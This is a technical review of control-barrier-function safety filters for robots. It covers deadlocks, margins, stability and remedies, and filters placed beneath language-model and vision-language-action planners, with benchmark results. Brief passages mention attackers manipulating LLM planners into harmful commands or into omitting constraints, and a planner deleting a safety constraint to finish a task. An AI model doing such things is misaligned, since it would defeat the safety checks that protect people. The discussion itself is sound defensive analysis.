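The filter's correction sets the part of the command along n to −αh and leaves the sideways part unchanged. At the pillar's surface, αh is zero, so only the sideways part remains. The robot stops where that part is also zero, which is where the nominal command points straight at the pillar's centre. It stops on the far side of the pillar from the goal, 4 m from the goal on the line through the centre.

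Raising the gain α can recover space, but it doesn't move this stopping point, so it can't remove the deadlock. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that every stopping point the filter adds lies on the boundary of the safe set, and that neither changing α nor describing the same set with a different h moves it. The proof covers any control-affine model with one barrier function, provided that the nominal controller alone would reach the goal from everywhere and some command always satisfies the barrier condition with a margin.

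### When a nudge is enough

Suppose the robot touches the pillar slightly to one side, at an angle φ from the line through the goal, measured at the pillar's centre. The sideways part of the command then moves it along the surface at

φ̇ = 0.75 sin φ

where 0.75 is k times the centre's distance from the goal, divided by the pillar's radius. Any offset grows, so a nudge frees the robot. From 1 cm off the line, it takes about five seconds to slide half a metre around the pillar, and from 1 mm off, about eight. Such a point is a saddle: the robot approaches it along one line and moves away from it in other directions. A real robot seldom stays at a saddle for long, because noise pushes it off, but it loses time there.

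With this controller, the robot slides along a surface in whichever direction brings it closer to the goal. The back of a round pillar is the pillar's farthest point from the goal, so sliding either way brings the robot closer. On a long flat wall, the robot slides to the point nearest the goal and stays there, returning if nudged. In general, a stopping point attracts the robot if the surface there is hollow, or if it is flatter than a circle drawn around the goal through that point.

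A round pillar can also trap a robot whose controller follows a path tightly. Suppose the controller drives the robot along the line to the goal with gain k₁ and corrects sideways error with gain k₂. Near the stopping point, the sideways error grows at a rate of 4k₁ − k₂. If k₂ is more than four times k₁, the error shrinks and the robot is stuck.

For models with two state variables, Mestres and Chen's group also count the stopping points, assuming that each is either a saddle or attracting. Around a single bounded obstacle, saddles always outnumber attracting points by one, so there is at least one saddle. If the safe set is bounded and in one piece, there are equal numbers of saddles and attracting points, and there may be none.

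A filtered robot may also repeat the same motion forever, which is called a limit cycle. A high enough linear gain rules this out with two state variables, but may not with three. In one example from the same paper, the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 whose centre is 2 units from the goal. The nominal controller pulls the state towards the axis through the goal and the ball six times as strongly as it moves the state along that axis, and also turns the state around the axis. A state that starts on a particular circle on the far side of the ball keeps going around that circle forever, whatever the gain. But the equations show that this circle is unstable. A state slightly inside it spirals in to an attracting stopping point, and one slightly outside it goes around the ball to the goal.

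### How a margin turns a gap into a trap

Two pillars of radius 0.5 m stand 0.16 m apart, and the goal is 2 m behind the gap. When the filter has a gain of 2, an exact model and no margin, a robot commanded to drive through at 1 m/s slows to about 0.66 m/s and gets through.

Now suppose the floor may move at up to 0.2 m/s, so the filter uses a robust margin σ of 0.2 m/s. On a still floor, this keeps the robot σ/α = 10 cm from each pillar, as if both pillars had a radius of 0.6 m. The inflated pillars overlap. On the centre line, a robot x metres short of the narrowest point is √(x² + 0.58²) metres from each pillar's centre. It stops where this distance equals 0.6 m:

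x = √(0.6² − 0.58²) ≈ 0.15 m

The two constraints together cancel any nominal command within 75° of straight ahead, so moving the goal a little to one side doesn't help. Nudging the robot doesn't help either, because while both constraints are active, the filter returns the robot to 10 cm from each pillar, and those two distances fix its position. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) proves a related result for linear models with several flat constraints. Any unstable direction must run along the boundaries of all the active constraints, and where two boundaries cross in a plane, no direction runs along both.

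The trap catches robots from a wide area. Every robot that starts beyond the pillars and between the two lines from the goal through the pillars' centres ends up in the pocket. Four metres from the goal, these lines are 2.3 m apart.

The robot could avoid this loss despite the uncertainty, because it can pass safely however the floor moves if it steers firmly towards the middle of the gap. The same was true in the earlier passage of the same width, where the filter's program had no solution. The margin closes any gap narrower than 2σ/α, here 20 cm. A slightly larger margin usually puts a few more centimetres of floor off limits, but at this threshold it prevents the robot from finishing the task. An observer that shrinks the margin can reopen the gap, as it did in the passage.

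A robot can still get trapped when one smooth function describes merged obstacles. Mestres and Chen's group analyse a peanut-shaped obstacle formed from two round lobes. If its waist curves inward, the middle of the waist attracts a robot whose velocity is controlled directly, whatever positive gains the nominal controller uses along the two axes.

### Safe but unstable

Some filtered machines keep moving instead of stopping. When the filter is active, it controls how fast h falls, but the machine's own dynamics determine its motion along the boundary. If that motion is unstable, the state can grow without limit while h stays positive.

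*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) studies linear models with any number of states and one flat constraint. The filtered machine follows one linear law when the filter is inactive and another when it is active. If the active law has a mode that grows without oscillating, some trajectories grow without limit. If it has an odd number of such modes, and every other mode either grows or decays, the filter also adds a stopping point. For a machine with one actuator, neither result depends on the nominal gain, α or the filter's cost function, so tuning them cannot prevent either problem.

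*Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) works out which starting states still reach the goal when the model has two states and one actuator. All of them do, at any gain, if the motion along the boundary is stable, but only those in a limited region do if it is unstable.

One example is a 1,725 kg car that is stable at every speed without the filter. The filter steers the front wheels to keep the sideslip angle, between where the car points and where it is going, from exceeding 2° on one side. Steering creates a side force on the front tyres that changes this angle at once, but the car then turns, which changes the angle in the opposite direction. Above 12.9 m/s the effect of the turning is larger, so each correction requires a larger one.

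At 10 m/s, the car returns to straight driving from every state. At 30 m/s, if it starts with no sideslip, it recovers only when its initial turn rate is between −5° and 29° per second. Outside this range, the filter still keeps the sideslip within 2°, but it keeps steering harder and the car keeps turning faster. The model does not limit steering angle or tyre grip, but a real car would reach its limits and could then lose the safety guarantee as well. Changing the gain alters the region from which the car recovers, but at 30 m/s no gain makes that region include every safe state.

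With more than two states, stability under both laws does not guarantee that the system reaches the goal. Kiss and colleagues give a three-state example in which the active and inactive laws are both stable and the goal is the only stopping point, yet nearly every trajectory they computed settled into a permanent oscillation. The 2026 theorem by Mestres, Mousavi and Ames guarantees that the system reaches the goal from every starting state only under an extra condition relating the two laws, which this example does not meet.

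### Stability margins while the filter is active

Stability margins measure how much error a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The gain margin is the range over which the strength of a correction can vary, and the phase and delay margins are the largest phase lag and time delay the loop can tolerate. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) calculates these margins for a linear model with one flat constraint, using the control law that applies while the filter is active. It assumes that the error affects only the filter's correction.

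In an aircraft example, the filter limits the roll rate to 0.4 radians per second. Without the filter, the control loop is stable at any positive gain and with a phase lag of up to about 73°. With the filter active, the loop becomes unstable if the correction is more than 1.8 per cent too strong or lags by more than 2.88°. The filtered loop remains stable with a delay of up to 1.09 seconds, so the phase limit applies to a slow oscillation, with a cycle of more than two minutes. The instability may therefore never appear if the filter is active only briefly.

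Making a filter safer can make the system less stable. Mousavi and colleagues prove that a correction stronger than intended always satisfies the barrier condition, while a weaker one violates it. A cautious designer therefore makes the correction too strong, as in the earlier conveyor belt example, where the filter commanded 25 per cent more than necessary. If the aircraft's filter does the same and the actuators are healthy, the aircraft stays within its roll limit, but the 25 per cent excess is far above the 1.8 per cent that stability allows.

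Redesigning the nominal controller raised the aircraft's upper gain limit from 1.018 to 16.58 times the intended correction. In a two-state example, the same method raised the limit from 1.29 to 6.16 and the phase margin from 33.8° to 90.8°. However, it reduced the tolerable delay from 1.50 to 1.18 seconds.

These exact margins apply only to the active law. The paper assumes that the whole loop is stable whenever both laws are stable, but the three-state example disproves this. The paper's certified gain ranges are narrower but more reliable, because for each range a single energy-like function decreases under both laws, which makes the whole loop stable.

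### What each remedy gives up

If the command varies continuously with the state, no remedy can remove every stopping point around a bounded obstacle, so the robot will fail to reach the goal from at least one starting state. At best, a designer can leave a single saddle point, which the robot can escape with a small push.

The simplest change is to reweight the filter's cost function. In the pillar example with k₂ = 5k₁, where the robot is trapped, giving sideways changes less than 0.8 times the weight of forward changes turns the trap into a saddle. The robot then swerves more than it would with the smallest possible correction. On a flat wall, changing the weights only moves the stopping point along the wall, so the robot escapes only if that point moves past the wall's end. In the pocket between two pillars, no weighting that treats left and right alike frees a robot heading straight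 for the gap.

Another remedy forces the robot to move around the obstacle. *Using Circulation to Mitigate Spurious Equilibria in Control Barrier Function* (2023) adds a constraint that requires a minimum speed along the obstacle's surface when the robot is close to it. In the paper's example, this removes a whole line of attracting points. *Proactive Local-Minima-Free Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a similar constraint. Both keep the barrier condition, so safety is unaffected as long as the program has a solution. But the robot always goes around in the direction the designer chose, even if the other way is shorter. The constraint may also divert a robot that would have passed the obstacle without it.

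Circulation can also fail in the pocket. If the robot has to circle both pillars anticlockwise, one constraint requires it to move forward into the closed gap and the other requires it to move back, so no command satisfies both. *Collision Avoidance for Convex Primitives via Differentiable Optimization* (2024) suggests merging the barrier functions into one and circling the combined obstacle. Merging requires an extra offset to cover the approximation error, and this offset takes up more space. The paper assumes that the program has a solution, and its analysis of stopping points doesn't apply to barriers that change with time, as they do around moving obstacles.

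A temporary detour may be enough to free robots that block each other. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) reports deadlock with every barrier method it tested in a long multi-vehicle task. Once two vehicles have kept similar headings for a second, its remedy commands them to turn away from each other for 100 time steps. These commands still go through the filter, so the main drawback is lost time. The method in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) speeds up one robot and slows down another, using the smallest change in speed that breaks the symmetry. The paper's argument that such a command always exists assumes no limits on the robots' commands.

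A designer can also choose the nominal controller and the filter together. For linear models with one flat constraint, Mestres, Mousavi and Ames turn this into a convex optimisation problem, and any solution guarantees that the robot reaches the goal from every starting point. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, instead train the nominal gain, the cost weights and α on simulated runs with the filter in place. They tested this on a robot with direct velocity control. In a scene with five elliptical obstacles, the initial controller had three attracting traps. After training, only saddles remained, and the robot reached the goal from every sampled start.

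The proof in Chen and colleagues' paper guarantees only that the nominal controller stays stable during training. The paper shows only by experiment that the traps disappear. Training also uses a single arrangement of obstacles. To save computation, the five-obstacle test merged the barriers into one smooth function, which can close gaps between obstacles. With the published smoothing setting, two pillars of radius 0.5 m would merge if they were less than about 7 cm apart, even with no model error. This kind of redesign also cannot remove some traps. Mestres and Chen's group describe a hook-shaped obstacle that traps a machine with one actuator under every stabilising linear controller.

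Many engineers would make the planner responsible for getting around obstacles, which is fair only if the planner accounts for what the filter forbids. In the two-pillar scene, a planner whose map includes the inflated pillars can send the robot around them. From 2 m in front of the gap, the trip to the goal is then 4.7 m instead of 4 m. If the map includes only the real pillars, it shows a 16 cm gap, and the planner sends the robot through it. When the robot stops, replanning from the same map gives the same route.

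To know that, it needs the filter's inflated boundaries, updated whenever an observer changes the margin. If the robot takes time to brake, the boundaries also depend on its speed, so a map of forbidden positions is not enough.

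## What changes when a language model gives the commands

A language-model planner works in words and usually has no map of the filter's boundaries. It breaks a request such as "put the can in the box" into subtasks, and other software turns each subtask into positions and speeds. The filter works as before, but the layers above it add their own errors, some of which keep the robot out of space it could safely use.

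### From an instruction to a filtered command

*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SAFER that contains all of these layers. One language model writes a list of steps for each robot. A second checks the list for hazards, such as two robots working in the same space, and the first revises the list. The second model also writes constraints, such as "Robot 1 must not collide with table A".

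Two parsers then translate this output. The first turns steps into goals. For "Move Robot 1 to table A", it looks up the table's position and sets a goal 60 cm away, with the robot facing the table. It splits "pick the can" into four motions: align the gripper, reach, close and lift. The second parser turns constraints into barrier functions. It encloses a table in a fixed polygon and a person in a region that moves with them. Some barriers apply throughout the task and others only during certain steps.

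A tracking controller drives the robot towards the current goal, and the filter corrects the controller's commands by solving the usual quadratic program. In a demonstration with two robot arms, one arm drew back from a spray can when a person approached, then picked up the can, and the robots finished the task.

Khan and colleagues report that SAFER reduced safety violations by 47 per cent with the language model GPT-4o and by 77.5 per cent with DeepSeek-r1. Another language model counted the violations by checking written plans for 40 tasks against 15 kinds of risk. The scores therefore do not measure how conservative the filter is, and doubling every margin in it would leave them unchanged. The 77.5 per cent figure also reflects a change of model, because the baseline was GPT-4o without the safety checks.

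### What the filter guarantees

The nominal command appears only in the quadratic program's objective, ‖u − u_nom‖², and not in the barrier constraint, so no command can loosen the constraint. If a planner's command is 10 m/s, the filter still limits the wall robot's speed to 2h.

This protection matters because attackers can manipulate language models. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, review attacks that make planners order harmful actions. They point out that a command's danger depends on the robot's state, so "move forward" is safe in open space but not at the edge of a cliff. A check on the wording alone would miss this difference, but a barrier function depends directly on the state.

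The guarantee covers only the geometric limits in the filter's model, and it holds only if the model, the perception and the margin are right. Perception is often the weakest of the three when the robot relies on cameras. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a filter for vision-language-action (VLA) policies. Its safety theorem assumes that the system has picked the right obstacle and enclosed all of it in an ellipsoid. The theorem covers only the hand of the robot arm, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

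An attacker must also be unable to change the constraints. In SAFER, a language model writes them, so a misleading input could cause it to omit one, which the filter would then not enforce. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, avoid part of this risk by building collision constraints directly from camera data. Their language model only adds to these constraints, for example by banning the arm from carrying a cup of water above a laptop. If it omits that ban, the arm may spill water on the laptop but still won't collide with it.

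Geometric limits cannot determine whether the robot should carry out a task at all. Handing a knife to a small child may take the same arm motion as handing one to an adult, and both can satisfy every limit on distance and speed. A designer could add a constraint that keeps knives away from children, but only if they anticipated the need for it. Some actions also bypass the filter. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter called KNOWS that passes every gripper command through unchanged, so the arm could drop a glass without violating a constraint.

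### Goals inside the forbidden region

The planner has no information about the margin, so it can set goals that the filter stops the robot from reaching. In SAFER, goals and barriers come from separate parsers, and Khan and colleagues describe no check that the two are compatible. Suppose the polygon around table A and the robust margin together keep the robot at least 65 cm from the table's position. The goal at 60 cm is then inside the forbidden region, and the robot stops 5 cm short. If the arm can't reach the can from there, the later steps fail too.

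This is easy to fix for a single goal. A robot with direct velocity control can hold its position only where α(h) is at least σ, so the parser could test each goal against this condition and move any that fail.

Routes are harder, because the margin may close a gap that leads to a permitted goal. *Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) studies this problem for neural networks that generate whole paths. Zhang and colleagues argue that small corrections work poorly when a new constraint blocks every path of the kind the network has chosen. Their method first steers the network towards paths with more clearance, then uses a barrier function filter to correct any remaining violations. In navigation and robot-arm tests, it reached goals more often and needed less correction than filters that only repaired the finished path. The planner in these tests was not a language model,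 but the same sequence would suit one.

### When the target becomes an obstacle

A filter that treats every object as an obstacle keeps the gripper away from the object it has to pick up. Hu and colleagues cite this as an example of the overly conservative behaviour that results from simply adding a barrier function to a VLA policy. Some part of the system has to decide which objects the robot may touch.

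AEGIS uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to name the single most critical obstacle. A detector locates it, and the filter avoids only that object, so the filter normally doesn't block the robot from grasping its target. If the model names the target by mistake, the filter prevents the grasp. If it names a harmless object, the filter won't stop the robot from hitting the real obstacle.

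KNOWS instead treats everything except the target as an obstacle. It identifies the target from the VLA policy's attention weights, which are numbers showing how strongly each part of the image affects the policy's output. KNOWS scores each object by adding up the weights on it over recent time steps and adjusting for its size in the image, then exempts the object with the highest score. It repeats this 20 times a second, so the exemption can change as the arm moves from one object to the next. When the two highest scores are too close, KNOWS exempts nothing, and the arm can't grasp its target until the scores are further apart.

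Vision-language models vary widely in how well they recognise danger. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, showed eleven of them images of a robot arm and asked whether the arm had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. The arm had done so in half of the 500 cases. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, raised a false alarm in 4.8 per cent of the harmless cases but caught only 56.4 per cent of the failures, so a filter that relied on it would miss many dangers. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6 per cent of the failures but raised a false alarm in 64.4 per cent of the harmless cases, so a filter that relied on it would rule out most harmless states.

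### Distances taken from vague words

In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) use a language model to turn instructions such as "be quiet around the bed" into numbers. The model fills in a form with the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a top speed and a top turning rate. They prompt it to ask for clarification if an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another. Otherwise, it chooses the numbers itself.

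The buffer distance that the language model sets can determine whether the robot finishes its task. Suppose a delivery robot 50 cm wide has to pass between a hospital bed and a wall 1.6 m away, and the filter already keeps it 20 cm from the wall. If the language model sets a 50 cm buffer around the bed, the robot needs 1.2 m and can get through. If it sets a 1 m buffer, the robot needs 1.7 m and cannot pass.

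A designer can measure how fast a floor moves and set the margin accordingly, but no comparable measurement shows how far away "quiet" is. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes a scheme in which a language model occasionally adjusts settings such as goals and constraints, and a fast controller does the rest. If a setting is wrong by at most δ, and the command changes by at most L per unit change in the setting, the command is wrong by at most Lδ. Engineers could then treat the language model's mistake like any other bounded disturbance. Du and Chan identify the lack of such a bound as a common gap in earlier surveys of the field.

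The form of the constraint can reduce the effect of a badly chosen number. For vague instructions, Feng and colleagues use a constraint that the robot can satisfy by being either far enough away or slow enough. The delivery robot could then pass the bed slowly even with the larger buffer. Their filter predicts trajectories instead of using a barrier function, but a barrier function could combine the two limits in the same way. They also report that a different language-based filter tended to mark too much space as unsafe, which kept the robot from completing its task.

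*SafeMind* (2026) describes a control system for four-legged robots in which a neural network sets a distance margin according to how severe or ambiguous an instruction is. The filter treats this margin as a hard or soft limit, depending partly on the network's confidence. This may avoid some needless detours, but a learned margin still has no proven error bound, and a soft limit gives no guarantee.

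### Telling the planner what is in the way

A filter corrects a command without giving a reason. If the robot stops in front of a gap that the safety margin has closed, the planner's only feedback is that the robot has not arrived, and it may issue the same subtask again. A VLA policy can repeat itself much faster. It receives almost the same image and predicts almost the same motion, which the filter cancels again. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* that such repeated corrections can leave an arm deadlocked beside an obstacle.

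The filter already computes most of what the planner needs. Along with the command, a quadratic program solver can return a multiplier for each constraint, a number that is positive only if that constraint is limiting the command. In the two-pillar example, both pillars' constraints would have positive multipliers. Software could use this to tell the planner that the robot needs a gap of 20 cm and has only 16 cm, and the planner could choose another route.

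The system should send such a message only after the robot has stopped making progress, because a constraint is also active when the filter is successfully guiding the robot past a chair. The planner should also not be able to delete the constraint, since deleting it would be the quickest way to complete the subtask.

SAFER has a feedback module that could carry these messages. It sends the planner reports of failures such as a misaligned gripper or an obstructed flight path, but Khan and colleagues do not describe any reports from the barrier function layer. There seems to be no published test of a filter that reports its active constraints to a language-model planner.

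Park, Hong and colleagues put the missing information into the filter instead. VLA policies usually predict a short sequence of actions at once, and the method uses this sequence to check whether an obstacle blocks the path ahead. If so, it scores a route to the left and one to the right on clearance, progress, length and distance from the original path. It then adds a term to the filter's cost that favours commands along the better route and back to the original path. The barrier constraint stays as strict as before. Average task success rose only slightly, from 62.8 to 65.0 per cent.

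### Filters that take instructions

Tabbara and colleagues trained a single filter that takes words as input instead of translating them into distances. Given camera images and an instruction such as "avoid the milk box", a neural network estimates whether an action will lead to a violation. If the network rates the action as unsafe, the filter samples other actions and chooses the one closest to the original that the network rates as safe. This is a learned reachability filter, not a barrier function filter, and it does not guarantee safety.

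In one simulated task, an arm had to move a block while avoiding one or two named objects. The nominal controller ignored the objects. Tabbara and colleagues ran every version in the same 50 scenes.

| Filter | Completed the task | Hit a named object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% |
| Given exact object positions | 60% | 46% |
| Using camera images | 40% | 46% |

With camera images, the filter reduced task success by 60 percentage points. It still reduced success by 40 points when given exact object positions, so better perception alone would recover at most a third of the loss. But the unfiltered arm completed the task without hitting a named object in only 24 per cent of runs, so many of the lost successes involved collisions that the user had forbidden.

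Tabbara and colleagues also checked whether the filter restricts the arm only where the instruction requires it. They placed two objects in each scene, named one in the instruction and sent the arm towards each in turn. In the block-moving task, the arm touched the named object in 26 per cent of runs and the other, which it was allowed to touch, in 74 per cent. In a table-wiping task, the figures were 38 and 56 per cent. The filter distinguishes between the objects, but the arm often failed to touch the permitted one.

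### Margins that depend on context

A geometric filter treats a person and a cardboard box in the same place almost the same way, although the person may suddenly step sideways. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) uses a vision-language model to adjust the filter's gain to account for this difference. The model takes the camera image and outputs a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the robot should yield. In tests, a box scored 0.36, a person 0.51 and a hospital bed 0.55.

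A higher score lowers the gain, so the robot turns away earlier. The gain cannot exceed a cap that depends only on distance and speed. The cap is 0.3 when the robot is moving at its full speed of 0.5 m/s and is at least 1.5 m from an obstacle. With that cap, the published formula gives a gain of about 0.22 for the box and about 0.14 for the person. If the model wrongly rates a person as harmless, the gain is still no higher than it would be without the model. If no rating arrives for 1.8 seconds, the filter sets the gain back to the cap. The model takes about 0.16 seconds per image, while the filter keeps running 60 times a second.

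In a simulated test with identical geometry, the robot kept 1.55 m from a person and 1.14 m from an object, compared with 0.96 m from both with the cap alone. The path around the object was 1.4 per cent longer than with the cap alone, whereas a fixed low gain that gave similar extra clearance made it 5.0 per cent longer. In a cluttered scene where a standing person suddenly started walking, the robot avoided the person in every trial, but it hit the person every time when it used any of three filters without visual input.

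*VLM-CASE* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving. A vision-language model classifies the conditions into one of a fixed set of categories, and a separate mapping turns the category into limits on acceleration and steering. Restricting the model to categories makes its influence easier to check than letting it output any number.

Chen and Chandra compared several fixed gains, but their nominal controller simply headed for the goal. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the margin or gain of a barrier function filter beneath a language-model planner and measured task success, so the effect of a larger margin in such a system remains unknown. The effect probably depends on the planner as well as the filter, since a margin that closes a gap reduces success less if the planner can find another route.

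### Do geometric filters refuse too much?

In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that geometric filters cause "over-refusal", meaning they block valid actions close to a boundary. They also say that the conservatism of barrier functions often lowers the success rate of the underlying policy. The only evidence they cite is the AEGIS paper.

In that paper, Hu and colleagues compared the filtered and unfiltered policies on four groups of tasks, with and without control of the hand's rotation. The filter raised the success rate in seven of the eight comparisons and lowered it only on long tasks with rotation included. Collisions often ruin a task, for example by knocking an obstacle in front of the target, so preventing them can help the robot finish.

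Hu and colleagues report that the filter sometimes pushes the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the policy then behaves erratically. Li and colleagues count this as part of over-refusal, but it can happen even when every correction is necessary. A better boundary or a smaller margin would keep the filter from blocking harmless actions, but a policy that behaves erratically after a necessary correction needs more training data or help returning to its path.

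Geometric filters probably still block some harmless actions, such as reaching into the empty part of the ellipsoid around a cup. In Tabbara and colleagues' tests, the arm failed to touch some permitted objects, which also suggests over-refusal, though their filter was learned, not geometric. A direct test would take the episodes that a policy completes without a collision on its own, repeat them with the filter on and count the failures. Hu and colleagues report only averages over all episodes, which combine any such failures with the tasks that succeeded only because of the filter.

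## What filters cost in tests on robot arms

Most measurements of how a barrier function filter affects task success come from SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Hu and colleagues built to test AEGIS. They took 16 tabletop tasks for a robot arm from the LIBERO benchmark and added everyday objects as obstacles. At Level I, the obstacle stands near the object the arm has to pick up. At Level II, it blocks the arm's path. Each task has 50 episodes at each level, for a total of 1,600. The tasks form four suites: Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the target, Goal varies the instruction, and Long chains several subtasks together. A collision does not end an episode, so an arm can knock over the obstacle and still succeed.

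The nominal controller was a LIBERO-trained version of π0.5, a VLA policy from Physical Intelligence. The table gives the results when the policy controlled both the position and rotation of the hand.

| Suite | Collision-free, no filter | Collision-free, AEGIS | Task success, no filter | Task success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
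| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points but lowered it by eight in the Long suite. Episodes were about the same length on average with and without the filter, but those in the Long suite took 8 per cent more steps with it.

Hu and colleagues report collisions and successes separately, so their table only sets limits on the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision. Without the filter, that share was at most 17.1 per cent, the share of episodes with no collision. With the filter, the shares of successful and collision-free episodes add up to 136.4 per cent (from 68.9 and 67.5), so at least 36.4 per cent of episodes must have been both. Collision-free success therefore at least doubled on average. For the Long suite alone,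 the limits are too wide to show whether it rose or fell.

### Why preventing collisions helps

Hu and colleagues saw collisions ruin tasks most often in the Object suite at Level I, where the obstacle stands beside the target.

The effect can be large on single tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) gives results by task for the version of the benchmark in which the policy controls only the hand's position. In one Object task at Level I, the unfiltered arm hit the obstacle in every episode and completed the task in 6 per cent of them. With AEGIS, it completed the task in 92 per cent, even though it still hit something in 68 per cent. In another, AEGIS raised success from 0 to 74 per cent.

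In this version, the filter also helped on the Long suite, raising success from 35.8 to 43.8 per cent. With rotation included, the filtered policy reached a similar 46.3 per cent, but the unfiltered policy reached 54.3 per cent. The filter's effect on long tasks therefore switched from a gain to a loss mainly because the unfiltered policy improved.

### Why corrections can make the policy fail

As described earlier, the filter can move the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data. Hu and colleagues call this safety-induced distribution shift, and it has more chances to occur in long tasks. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) points out that both subgoals of such a task may need an intervention. Its AEGIS figures are the ones Hu and colleagues published, so they are not a second measurement of the fall.

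Two later tests did not reproduce that fall. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, reran the AEGIS code but specified the obstacle themselves instead of using a vision-language model to identify it. On the Long suite, success rose from 39.5 per cent without the filter to 45.0 with it. Park, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar filter that received the obstacle's true starting position, and success over Levels I and II rose from 52.8 to 54.3 per cent. Either rise could be due to chance, and both tests differ from the original in other ways. Still, they suggest that some of the original fall came from identifying the wrong object as the obstacle, such as one that the arm had to fetch.

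Tests on a real arm give better evidence for distribution shift. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, gave the arm two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, and always placed an obstacle on the direct path. They used an AEGIS-type filter with two VLA policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, and trained each policy on three equal-sized sets of demonstrations. The demonstrator moved directly to the goal in the first set, took curved or offset paths with no obstacle present in the second, and steered over or around an obstacle in the third. The table gives task success over 20 attempts.

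| Filter and demonstrations | Sponge, π0.5 | Drawer, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, direct paths | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Filter, direct paths | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Filter, varied paths | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Filter, paths around obstacles | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The unfiltered arm hit the obstacle in every attempt, and the filtered arm never did. The last three rows use the same filter, kind of boundary and barrier condition. Changing only the demonstrations used to train π0.5 raised its success rate by 60 to 85 percentage points. Each entry comes from 20 attempts, so the percentages are rough, but a gap that large is not chance. Someone who saw only the second row might have blamed an overcautious filter and reduced its margin, when the policy needed different training.

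The policies still needed the filter after training on the new demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues switched it off in the sponge task, the π0.5 policy trained on varied paths hit the obstacle in 20 per cent of attempts, and the one trained on paths around obstacles hit it in 35 per cent. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures rose to 50 and 65 per cent.

A filter can also avoid distribution shift by slowing the arm without changing its path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues tested this in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) on a real arm that sorted blocks while a person reached for other blocks on the same table. The arm used a diffusion policy, which generates motions by gradually removing noise from random ones. It succeeded in 43 per cent of attempts with a barrier function filter and in 80 per cent with a filter that braked along the planned path. In three simulated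 tasks with a moving ball, the average success rates were 4 and 69 per cent respectively. In the recorded paths from the sorting task, the barrier function filter pushed the arm into regions that the demonstrations had not covered.

Braking works when the obstacle moves away by itself, as a person's hand does. If a carton blocks the path, a filter that can only brake will stop the arm in front of it permanently.

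### Plain success and collision-free success

Plain task success counts an episode as a success even if the arm knocks over a glass on its way to the target. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) shows that this measure can be misleading even without a filter. Across a group of policies tested on simulated household tasks, success ranged from 43.1 to 81.9 per cent, but the share of safe episodes stayed between 48.9 and 52.0 per cent. For every policy in the group, nearly half of all successes were unsafe. The policy with the highest success rate ranked sixth of nine for safety.

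A filter that prevents such collisions can lower plain success and still improve the result the robot's owner wants. Park, Zhang and colleagues found several such cases when they tested KNOWS, which updates the obstacle's position at every step. They compared it with the filter that receives the true starting position and never updates it. They also added a Level III to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stops. The table covers Level III, with 200 episodes per entry.

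| Suite | Plain success, no filter | Plain success, fixed position | Plain success, KNOWS | Collision-free success, no filter | Collision-free success, fixed position | Collision-free success, KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 86.5% | 79.5% | 66.5% | 14.5% | 34.0% | 54.5% |
| Object | 48.5% | 51.0% | 78.5% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 70.5% |
| Goal | 79.0% | 79.0% | 86.0% | 9.0% | 9.5% | 63.5% |
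| Long | 63.5% | 44.5% | 45.5% | 18.0% | 18.5% | 34.5% |

In the Spatial suite, KNOWS lowered the overall success rate by 20 percentage points but raised the collision-free success rate by 40. The share of episodes in which the arm completed the task but hit something fell from 72 per cent without the filter to 12 per cent with it.

In the Long suite, the fixed-position filter lowered plain success by 19 points and hardly changed collision-free success. Once the obstacle has moved, such a filter keeps the arm out of space that is now free and doesn't protect it from the obstacle itself.

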